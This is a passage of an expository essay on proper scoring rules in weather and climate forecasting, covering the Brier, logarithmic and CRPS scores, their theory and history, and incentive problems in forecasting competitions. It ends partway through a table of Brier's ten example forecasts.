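# Proper scoring rules in weather and climate forecasting, and their use to evaluate regression predictions

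## Probability forecasts of weather and the problem of judging them

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome that followed. Weather services use scoring rules to compare forecasting systems, and statisticians use them to compare and fit models that predict a whole distribution. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. Meteorologists needed such rules early because they issue forecasts every day and soon learn what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology and follow its spread into machine learning and economics, where researchers use scoring rules to draw out people's beliefs.

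### Forms a forecast can take

The simplest weather forecast gives a single value or outcome, such as a maximum temperature of 20 °C tomorrow, or "fog" or "no fog". Meteorologists call such a forecast deterministic because it does not state its uncertainty. A probabilistic forecast gives the probability the forecaster assigns to each outcome. For an event that either happens or does not, one number p is enough, such as 0.7 for rain. For a quantity sorted into ordered categories, the forecaster gives a probability for each category. A seasonal outlook, for example, might give 20% to a cold season, 30% to a normal one and 50% to a warm one.

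The fullest forecast of a quantity such as temperature is a probability distribution, usually written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), which gives the probability of an outcome at or below x. If a forecaster describes tomorrow's maximum temperature with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that has mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, then F(18) is 0.16, F(20) is 0.50 and F(22) is 0.84. Simpler forecasts follow from this function. The chance of more than 22 °C is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, the chance of a maximum between 18 and 22 °C is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, and the median, 20 °C, can serve as a single-value forecast. The median alone does not determine the rest of the distribution. A single-value forecast of 20 °C can also be written as a CDF, which is 0 below 20 °C and 1 from 20 °C upward, but this implies that the forecaster is certain of the outcome.

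Weather services usually start from an ensemble, a set of model runs for the same moment. They need one, as Recht (2026) explains in *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In*, because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small initial differences grow fast in a chaotic system. Forecasters therefore estimate a distribution of possible starting states, draw a few dozen from it and run the weather model forward from each. If it rains in 40 of 50 runs, the raw chance of rain is 80%. For temperature, the 50 values form a CDF that rises in steps of one fiftieth. The raw frequencies reflect the model's biases, so, as Recht notes, weather agencies adjust them against past events.

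Climatology is the long-run distribution of a weather quantity at a given place and season. A forecaster can estimate it from historical records, without a weather model, and issue it as the probability forecast for every day of that season. If it has rained on 30% of past July days in a town, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain on every July day. Climatology is a common baseline because a forecaster who cannot improve on it has added no information about the particular day.

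### Why one outcome settles nothing

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that does not prove the forecast wrong, because an 80% chance of rain implies a dry day one time in five. A single day can refute only a probability of 0 or 100%. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson reports the resulting complaint that "probability forecasts are never wrong".

The complaint is fair for one day but not for a series of days. If a forecaster says 80% on 100 days, and the days are independent of one another, rain should fall on about 80 of them, with a standard deviation of 4. Only 50 rainy days would be overwhelming evidence against the forecasts, although no single day contradicted any of them. For this reason the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose guidance the World Meteorological Organization hosts, advises verifying probability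 forecasts as a set. (Verification is the meteorologists' word for checking forecasts against what happened.)

A score for one day depends heavily on luck. If it rains, a forecaster who said 90% on a whim scores better than a careful colleague who said 60%. Over many days the luck evens out. Waghmare and Ziegel compare two forecasters by their mean scores over the same cases. They treat a score as a penalty, so they prefer the forecaster with the lower mean.

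The number of cases needed to judge forecasts depends on the event. Rare events leave small samples. Pooling data from many places and seasons enlarges them, but the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that this can hide differences in performance and bias the result toward the conditions that supply most of the data, such as regions dense with weather stations or days without severe weather.

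### Calibration and sharpness

Over a long enough series, probability forecasts should be calibrated (also called reliable), meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Recht imagines a place where it rains every Tuesday and Thursday and never on other days. A forecaster there who gives a 28.6% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, because two days in seven are rainy, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on Tuesday. A second forecaster who says 100% on Tuesdays and Thursdays and 0% otherwise is also perfectly calibrated. These forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones, an ability that meteorologists call discrimination or resolution. They are also sharper, meaning that the predictive distributions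 are more concentrated. Sharpness doesn't depend on the outcomes, so one can measure it before they are known.

For a full distribution, forecasters check calibration with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the value of the predictive CDF at the outcome. With the normal forecast above and an observed maximum of 22 °C, the PIT is F(22) = 0.84. If the predictive distributions are right, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat. A U-shaped histogram often means that the distributions are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle suggests that the distributions are too wide, and a slope suggests that the forecasts are biased high or low. For ensembles, meteorologists plot a histogram of the observation's rank among the ensemble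 values and read it in much the same way.

An ideal forecaster produces a flat histogram, but other forecasters can too. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed this with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four imaginary forecasters issued distributions for the outcome. One of them, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, issued a faulty forecast every time.

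| Forecaster | Distribution issued | Outcomes inside the central 90% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal, mean μ, variance 1 | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | Normal, mean 0, variance 2, in every round | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of the ideal distribution and a copy shifted by 1 up or down | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | Ideal distribution shifted by 0.5 up or down, or widened to variance 1.69 | 89.5% | 3.62 |

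All four PIT histograms are essentially flat and the intervals have nearly the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are the narrowest. Something similar happens with real forecasts. The same paper compares three ways of predicting hourly wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, over 5,136 hours in 2003. One is a naive method that takes the latest wind speed and uses the 19 most recent errors to set the spread around it. The other two are elaborate statistical models. For all three, the central 90% intervals contained between 88.4% and 90.4% of the outcomes, so on that evidence the naive method is as good as the other two.

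Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters should maximise the sharpness of their predictive distributions, subject to calibration, and much of the field has since adopted this aim. A sharp forecast that is not calibrated is overconfident, but among calibrated forecasters, the sharper is better.

The principle is a guide that rests on a conjecture, deliberately stated loosely, that following it amounts to pursuing the ideal forecast. The conjecture fails if "calibrated" means only that the PIT values are uniform, because a pair of forecasts can satisfy this condition and still have a smaller total variance than the true distributions. A stricter notion of calibration has to rule such cases out. In practice, two separate criteria also don't give a ranking when one forecaster is slightly better calibrated and another slightly sharper. Proper scoring rules assess calibration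 and sharpness together and return one number.

### Hedging

Judging forecasts by a single number can be misleading, as meteorologists found long before they issued probabilities to the public. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an experiment in the spring of 1884, in which J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", 2,708 (96.6%) were correct. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

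Finley's warnings were informative. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 warnings and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a warning. Yet each warning was still more likely to be wrong than right, and by withdrawing all 100 he would have gained 72 correct forecasts and lost 28. A forecaster who wants to maximise the percentage correct should warn only when the chance of a tornado exceeds one half, which for an event this rare is hardly ever. Within six months of Finley's paper, three critics had proposed other measures, under which the same forecasts scored 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142, where 1 is perfect. Murphy observes that many of the questions they raised were still open a century later.

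In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau (1950) noted that people had argued about verification for more than half a century, in part because the forecasts with the best scores need not be the most useful ones. Under such a system, a forecaster must either ignore the scores or let the scores determine the forecast by "hedging" or "playing the system", which means forecasting something other than what one thinks will occur in the hope of a better score. Hedging is tempting because, as Brier remarked, it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather.

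Brier concluded that a verification scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and he doubted that any scheme could satisfy this in general. He made an exception for probability forecasts, and proposed a score for them based on the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. The Weather Bureau tried it for some months on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Some forecasters objected at first. Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at discovering how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

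Murphy later used the term consistency for the correspondence between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgement, which hedging destroys. He distinguished it from quality, the match between forecast and outcome, and from value, the benefit to someone who has a decision to make. The distinction matters because forecasters can have good reasons to hedge. For example, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that failing to forecast fog at an airport costs so much that deliberate overforecasting may be justified. A probability forecast makes this unnecessary, at least if the airport knows its own costs, because the forecaster can report an honest 10% and the airport can decide that this is high enough to act on.

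### From Brier's score to a general theory

Researchers outside meteorology soon took up Brier's problem. In *Rational Decisions*, first published in 1952, Good (1992) suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. This was the origin of the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state propriety clearly, in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as finding a rule for paying a weatherman, based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, under which he would reveal "his actual subjective probabilities".

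Meanwhile, probability forecasts became routine. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a 1984 review by Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler. This produced very large sets of forecasts, and Murphy spent much of his career on methods for evaluating them. In 1973 he showed how to split Brier's score into parts for reliability, resolution and the uncertainty of the weather itself.

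Until the mid-1970s the theory dealt mostly with events and categories. In 1976 James Matheson and Winkler extended it to continuous quantities. Their paper, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, introduced the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), now the most popular score in meteorology for quantities such as temperature. Gneiting and Raftery characterised proper scoring rules for outcomes of any kind in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2004 technical report that became a widely cited journal article in 2007. They treated a score as a reward to maximise, whereas most later work treats it as a penalty, so that lower is better. They also proposed using the rules to fit models, by choosing a strictly proper rule that suits the problem and finding the parameters with the best mean score on the data. With the logarithmic score, this is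 maximum likelihood.

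## What makes a scoring rule proper

Write S(P, y) for the penalty a forecaster pays if she issued the distribution P and the outcome was y. She doesn't yet know y when she chooses her forecast, so she can only work out the penalty she expects. If she believes that the outcome follows the distribution Q, the expected penalty is

S(P, Q) = the mean of S(P, y) over outcomes y drawn from Q.

The scoring rule S is proper if, for all distributions P and Q,

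S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q).

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes Q cannot improve her expected score by reporting anything other than Q. It is strictly proper if any other report makes her expected score worse. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. One natural penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, |p − y|. She pays 1 − p with probability 0.7 and p with probability 0.3, so she expects to pay

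0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

This falls steadily as p rises, and her best report is 100%. Under the squared penalty (p − y)², which is the Brier score, she expects to pay

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is smallest, at 0.21, when she says 70%. The table gives her expected penalties under these rules and two others. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The last column simply counts misses: it treats any report of 50% or more as a forecast of rain and charges 1 if that turns out wrong.

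| Report | Absolute | Squared | Logarithmic | Miss count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 70% (her belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The squared and logarithmic penalties are strictly proper. The miss count is proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% can't expect to do better by reporting another number, but it isn't strictly proper, because reporting 51% or 100% does just as well. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that most improper rules can be made proper by replacing each forecast with the report that would be best for someone who believed it, and then scoring that report. Under the absolute penalty the best report is always 0 or 1, so this method turns the absolute penalty into the miss count, known in machine learning as the misclassification rate. This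 removes the reason to exaggerate, but 51% and 99% forecasts still get the same score.

### Plausible penalties that fail

Intuition can also mislead when the forecast is a full distribution. The linear score, which is minus the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, is improper, though it seems fair because it rewards a high density where the outcome falls. Gneiting and Raftery show this with a forecaster who believes in a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Her expected penalty is −0.28 if she reports that distribution. It improves to −0.38 if she reports a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, although she thinks the outcome has a 62% chance of falling outside that interval.

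Statisticians have also judged models by the squared error of the predicted mean plus the predicted variance, which rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes in a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C expects a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8 if she reports those values, but only 4 if she reports the same mean with a standard deviation of zero. Dividing the squared error by the predicted variance instead rewards overstating the uncertainty. Her expected penalty is then 1 if she reports a standard deviation of 2 °C and 0.25 if she reports 4 °C, and it approaches zero as the reported standard deviation grows.

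These faults matter even when nobody is trying to game the score. An analyst who tunes a model's parameters to minimise an improper score will introduce the same distortion that a forecaster gaming it would choose. In *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, Bröcker and Smith (2007) argue that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way, and that this justifies using them whether or not anyone wants to influence forecasters.

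### Entropy and divergence

The expected squared penalty in the rain example has two parts. The 0.21 is there even for a forecaster who reports exactly what she believes, and (p − 0.7)² is what she adds by reporting something else. Every proper score splits this way. The entropy of the score is the expected penalty of an honest forecaster,

H(Q) = S(Q, Q),

and the divergence is the extra cost of reporting P when the outcome follows Q,

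d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(Q).

A scoring rule is proper if the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper if the divergence is also zero only when P = Q. For the squared penalty and an event with probability q, the entropy is q(1 − q), which is largest at 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The divergence is (p − q)².

For the logarithmic penalty, the entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which Claude Shannon used to measure information. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one distribution is from another. It isn't symmetric. With a true chance of 70%, reports of 50% and 90% each add 0.04 to the expected squared penalty. They add 0.08 and 0.15 to the expected logarithmic penalty, so the overconfident report adds nearly twice as much as the overly cautious one.

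### Every proper score comes from a concave curve

A proper score can be rebuilt from its entropy. McCarthy found this for outcomes with finitely many categories, the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it for outcomes of any kind. Their theorem covers regular scores, whose expected penalties are finite, except that a forecaster may receive an infinite penalty when something they called impossible happens. A regular score is proper if and only if it comes from a concave entropy function by the construction below, and strictly proper if and only if that function is strictly concave.

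For a yes-or-no event the construction is a drawing. Put the probability q of the event on the horizontal axis and draw a smooth concave curve H(q), one that bends downward like an arch. A forecaster who reports p picks the point on the curve above p. Draw the tangent there. The penalty if the event happens is the height of the tangent at the right edge, where q = 1, and the penalty if it doesn't is the height at the left edge, where q = 0:

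S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p)

Here H′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. If a forecaster believes q but reports p, her expected penalty is q times the right-hand height of the tangent at p plus 1 − q times its left-hand height, which equals the tangent's height at q. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so her expected penalty is at least H(q), and it equals H(q) if she reports q, because the tangent then touches the curve there. The divergence is the gap between the tangent and the curve at q.

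Conversely, every proper scoring rule has a concave honest penalty H(q). Under any scoring rule, the expected penalty for a fixed report p is a straight line in q. If the rule is proper, H(q) is the lowest of these lines at each q. The minimum of a family of straight lines is always concave, and the line for report p touches it at q = p.

The squared penalty comes from H(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. Then S(p, 1) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)², and S(p, 0) = p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p². At p = 0.9, the curve has height 0.09 and slope −0.8, so its tangent is 0.01 at q = 1, 0.81 at q = 0, and 0.25 at q = 0.7, the figure in the table. Shannon's entropy has slope log((1 − p)/p), and the same calculation gives S(p, 1) = −log p and S(p, 0) = −log(1 − p).

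The miss count comes from a curve made of two straight pieces, the smaller of q and 1 − q. All reports on the same side of 50% share a tangent, so the forecaster has no reason to choose between them. The absolute penalty shows that a concave curve alone does not make a rule proper. An honest forecaster's expected penalty under it is 2q(1 − q), which is concave, and Brehmer and Gneiting point out that the Brier score has the same entropy (in Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain). But the straight line for a report p under the absolute penalty has slope 1 − 2p, half the slope of the curve at p. The line therefore crosses the curve instead of touching it, and a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by reporting a probability other than q.

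For general outcomes, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane in the space of distributions, and the reasoning is the same. There are therefore as many proper scores as concave functions, so choosing one requires some further principle.

### The logarithmic score

For a continuous quantity, the logarithmic score is −log f(y), where the predictive density f replaces the probability. Meteorologists often call it the ignorance score and take logarithms to base 2, so a difference of one unit, or bit, between two forecasts means that one gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did.

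The sum of a forecaster's logarithmic scores is the negative log of the probability she gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Suppose she gives 70% and 60% chances of rain on two days when it rains, and 20% on a third day that stays dry. She gave the sequence a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, and her three penalties add up to −log 0.336 = 1.09. If a statistical model issues the forecasts, that product is the model's likelihood, so fitting the model by minimizing this score is maximum likelihood estimation.

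The logarithmic score is also related to a gambler's winnings. In *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”*, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research connects it to Kant's idea that people show how firmly they believe something by what they will bet on it. Suppose a bookmaker gives rain a 20% chance and pays five times the stake if it rains. A gambler who gives rain a 50% chance puts half her money on rain and half on no rain. If it rains, she ends up with 2.5 times her starting money, and the bookmaker's penalty exceeds hers by log 2.5 = 0.92. If she splits all her money according to her probabilities every day, the logarithm of her fortune changes each day by the difference between their penalties.

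The best-known drawback of the logarithmic score is its infinite penalty. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, her mean score is infinite from that day on, however good her later forecasts are, whereas her Brier score for that forecast would be only 1. Defenders can reply that she claimed the event was impossible, and that a model which gives zero probability to the data has zero likelihood. But zeros often arise by accident. If none of the 50 runs in an ensemble produces rain, the raw forecast is 0%, though nobody would be certain of a dry day. Anyone using the score has to adjust such forecasts first, for example by adding one imaginary wet run and one dry one, which turns 0 out of 50 into 1 out of 52.

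Density forecasts cause a subtler problem because weather stations round their readings. A forecaster who knows that temperatures come in whole degrees can put a very narrow, very tall spike of density on each whole number and make her logarithmic penalty as low as she likes, without knowing anything more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a prediction challenge at a 2005 machine-learning workshop in Southampton. The problem disappears if forecasters give probabilities for the rounded values instead.

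### Whether near misses deserve credit

A score is local if the penalty depends on the forecast only through the probability, or density, it gave to the outcome that occurred. Every score for a yes-or-no event is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. With three or more outcomes, locality is a severe restriction. In *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, Benedetti (2010) requires that scores for separate forecasts add up and that the score be local and strictly proper. Only the logarithmic score meets all three requirements.

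With three outcomes, a proper score that depends only on the probability given to what happened must be logarithmic. Let s(p) be the penalty for having given that outcome probability p. A forecaster with beliefs q₁, q₂, q₃ who reports them honestly must not be able to lower the expected penalty by shifting a little probability from one outcome to another, which requires q₁s′(q₁) = q₂s′(q₂). The third outcome can absorb any change in q₂, so this must hold as q₂ varies and q₁ stays fixed. Therefore q·s′(q) is the same negative constant for every q, and s(q) must be a positive multiple of −log q, plus a constant. With two outcomes, q₂ can't vary while q₁ stays fixed, so other scores, such as the Brier score, also meet the condition.

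For continuous quantities, the result holds if "local" means that the score depends only on the density at the outcome. If the score may also depend on the density's slope and curvature there, other rules qualify, such as the Hyvärinen score. Researchers use this score to fit models whose densities they know only up to a constant factor.

The usual argument for locality is that the outcome tests only the probability given to what happened, so it doesn't matter how the forecaster spread the remaining probability among things that didn't happen. The statistician José Bernardo took this position in 1979 about how to judge a scientist's final conclusions. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) also criticizes the alternatives, above all the CRPS, which integrates the Brier score over all thresholds of a quantity. For any given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at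 the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave almost no probability to values there.

Suppose a cold front may or may not arrive by noon tomorrow, and the forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 °C, one centred on 10 °C and the other on 20 °C. If the noon temperature is 10 °C, the CRPS is 2.6. If it is 15 °C, the CRPS is 2.2, which is better, although the forecast gave 15 °C a density more than 100,000 times lower than 10 °C. The logarithmic penalty is 1.6 at 10 °C and 13.4 at 15 °C. Du concludes that evaluations of probability forecasts should always include the logarithmic score. He also notes that a smooth change of variable, such as from wind speed to wind power, does not alter how this score ranks forecasts, but may alter the rankings given by the other scores he considers.

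Since around 1970, many meteorologists have taken the other side, arguing that a score should also reward probability placed near the outcome. Suppose two forecasters each give "warm" a 40% chance, but one gives 50% to "normal" and 10% to "cold", while the other gives 10% to "normal" and 50% to "cold". If the season turns out warm, their logarithmic penalties are identical, even though the first put most of her remaining probability on the category closest to the outcome. A grid operator who planned on her forecast would have been better prepared. Gneiting and Raftery make the same complaint about densities, where the logarithmic score gives no credit for high probabilities close to the outcome. They think sensitivity to distance is particularly desirable for forecasts with several peaks, but Du finds it misleading for those forecasts.

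I think the disagreement is mostly about purpose. Someone asking which of two models describes the atmosphere better should mind that one of them gave 15 °C almost no probability, and the likelihood is the right measure of that. Someone whose losses grow with the size of the error in degrees has good reason to want a score that gives credit for near misses. Only the first purpose requires locality, and Du's examples don't show that a distance-sensitive score rewards dishonest forecasts. The CRPS is strictly proper, so a forecaster who adds humps they don't believe in will score worse on average.

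### Equitability and consistency

To prevent hedging, meteorologists have wanted scores to have equitability and consistency as well as propriety. Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, discusses all three properties and remarks that none is fully understood.

A score is equitable if all unskilled forecasts of a certain type, such as constant ones, get the same expected score. This is appealing because it seems odd for one unskilled forecast to beat another. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, proved that a score cannot be both proper and equitable if it is a mean of separate penalties for each forecast. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Under the Brier score, always forecasting 30% gets an average penalty of 0.21, always forecasting 50% gets 0.25, and always forecasting 0% gets 0.30. An equitable score would make these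 penalties equal, but a strictly proper score must make the first the lowest, since 30% is the correct probability for someone who knows only the climate. The absolute penalty is equitable only when the event happens half the time.

They regard propriety as more fundamental than equitability, which they consider largely irrelevant for probability forecasts. That seems right. In his slides *Playing the score*, Jolliffe describes the worry behind equitability, which is that a forecaster who knows she has little skill can score better by switching to an unskilled forecast. If the score is proper, though, she will switch to climatology, which is an honest forecast for someone who knows nothing about the particular day.

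Consistency concerns single-value forecasts. The forecaster has a distribution in mind but must state one number, and follows a directive such as "forecast the mean". A score is consistent with the directive if following it minimises the expected score, as it does for the mean under squared error. (Murphy's use of the word, for agreement between forecast and judgement, is a different one.)

### Forecasters who want to win

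Propriety guarantees honest reports only from a forecaster who wants to minimise her expected penalty. Suppose instead that she gets a bonus if tomorrow's Brier penalty is below 0.04, and she believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, her penalty is at least 0.09, so she cannot get the bonus. If she says 85%, she gets the bonus if it rains, so she believes she has a 70% chance of getting it.

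Prizes for the best forecaster have the same effect. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance, respectively. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. This happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball games, said afterwards that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

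Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of choosing a single winner makes honesty strictly best for every possible set of beliefs. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many ways the contest can come out, so some different reports must always lead to the same result. They instead propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises with her own proper score and falls with the average score of the others. With two forecasters and a Brier penalty, her chance is one half plus half the difference between the opponent's penalty and her own. The forecaster who believes the probability is 80% then has a 0.505 chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 0.485 chance if she reports 100%. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect what she should report, because she can only win the prize or not, whereas someone paid her score in money might shade her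 report to avoid a large loss.

The figures also show that the lottery is close to a coin toss on a single event, which is the method's weakness. It can be extended to many independent events by holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, this needs on the order of n log n events to identify the best of n forecasters, compared with log n for the ordinary contest if entrants are honest, and no major competition seems to have used it.

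*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem can persist even with many events, although many organisers assume it fades. In its example, one forecaster knows the chance of every event, say 90%, and all the others know nothing and report 50%. If she reports 90%, she beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the events fail to happen. If she reports 70%, that limit rises to 40%, so she is more likely to win even though her expected score is worse. The incentive is small in this case because, by my calculation, an honest expert loses only about once in 1,200 contests of 32 events. The paper also proves that two contestants will be nearly honest if they are uncertain enough about each other and about the outcomes.

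Srinivasan and colleagues blame luck in the outcomes. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, a good forecaster who said 6% gets a poor score. Their alternative method scores each entrant against a weighted combination of rivals' forecasts, with the weights chosen after the fact to fit the outcomes. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's later accuracy better than the usual scores did. It is not known whether honest forecasting is the best strategy under this method, because Srinivasan and colleagues could analyse the incentives only for an idealised contest scored against the true probabilities.

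A forecaster who can choose her questions can improve her average score by skipping the hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that someone with a mean Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90% if she wants to protect her average, even if she knows the probability exactly. Her expected score at 10% or 90% is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and it is worse anywhere in between. A proper score gives her the best expected result for reporting honest probabilities on the questions she answers, but it doesn't make her answer the hard ones. Weather services mostly avoid this problem because they forecast every day, including when the weather is hard to predict.

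### When proper scores disagree

The true distribution gets the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, but two such rules can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently. Suppose frost has a 10% chance every night, forecaster A always says 1%, and forecaster B always says 20%. On average, A gets the better Brier score and B gets the better logarithmic score.

| Forecast | Mean squared penalty | Mean logarithmic penalty |
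|---|---|---|
| A: 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| B: 20% | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| Truth: 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |

A scores better under the squared penalty, and B scores better under the logarithmic one. These are long-run means, so more nights of data won't make the two penalties agree.

A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, explains the difference. Suppose a gardener can cover her plants at a cost of c, expressed as a fraction of what she would lose to frost. She should cover them when the chance of frost exceeds c. If she leaves them uncovered and frost comes, she loses 1 − c more than she needed to. If she covers them and no frost comes, she wastes c. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of these avoidable losses over all values of c. The Brier score weights all values equally, while the logarithmic score weights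 them by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at c = 0.01 as at c = 0.5. Forecaster A misleads gardeners with c between 0.01 and 0.10 into leaving their plants uncovered, and B misleads those with c between 0.10 and 0.20. The two ranges are about equally wide, so the Brier scores are close, but the logarithmic score gives the lower range far more weight.

Proper scores can also disagree about which of two full distributions is the better forecast. Du compares two forecasts of a quantity that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the wide forecast has the better expected logarithmic score (1.74 against 2.23) and the narrow one has the better expected CRPS (0.61 against 0.66). Waghmare and Ziegel consider such disagreement unsurprising and unavoidable, and conclude that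 an evaluator has to choose a score that suits the application.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that all scores suitable for the task rank two forecasters the same way if both use correct models without estimation error and one knows at least everything the other knows. This follows from the concavity of entropy. Extra information splits one forecast into several that average to the original, and the mean entropy of those forecasts can't exceed the entropy of the original.

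Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions, and even honest, perfectly calibrated ones can fail them. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On 30% of days, one forecaster knows whether it will rain and says 0% or 100%; on the rest, this forecaster says 50%. Another says 20% on half of the days and 80% on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better mean Brier score (0.160 against 0.175), but the first has the better mean logarithmic score (0.485 against 0.500). Someone for whom protection against rain costs half of the possible loss does better with the second forecaster, while someone for whom it costs a tenth does better with the first.

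## The Brier score for event probabilities

Brier defined his score for events with any number of categories, not only for rain or no rain. On each occasion i the forecaster gives every category j a probability pᵢⱼ. The outcome yᵢⱼ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. Over n occasions the score is

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)².

A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if she is always right and 2 if she is always wrong, because each wrong forecast incurs a penalty of 1 for the category she named and 1 for the category she ruled out. According to the IMSC, a series of international meetings on statistical climatology, Brier always called this measure the P score.

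For a yes-or-no event, most people now use a shorter form that scores only the probability of the event itself:

mean Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The modern Brier score for a yes-or-no event runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes. A forecast that is 0.3 too low on rain is also 0.3 too high on no rain, so the original score is always double the modern one for the same forecasts. Comparing scores from different papers requires knowing which version each paper uses.

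Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The table compares the forecaster's score with those of three constant forecasts. The first two are Brier's, and the last follows from the same formula.

| Forecast for the ten occasions | Brier's form (0 to 2) | One-event form (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's own probabilities | 0.19 | 0.095 |
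| 30% every time | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 20% every time | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0% every time | 0.60 | 0.30 |

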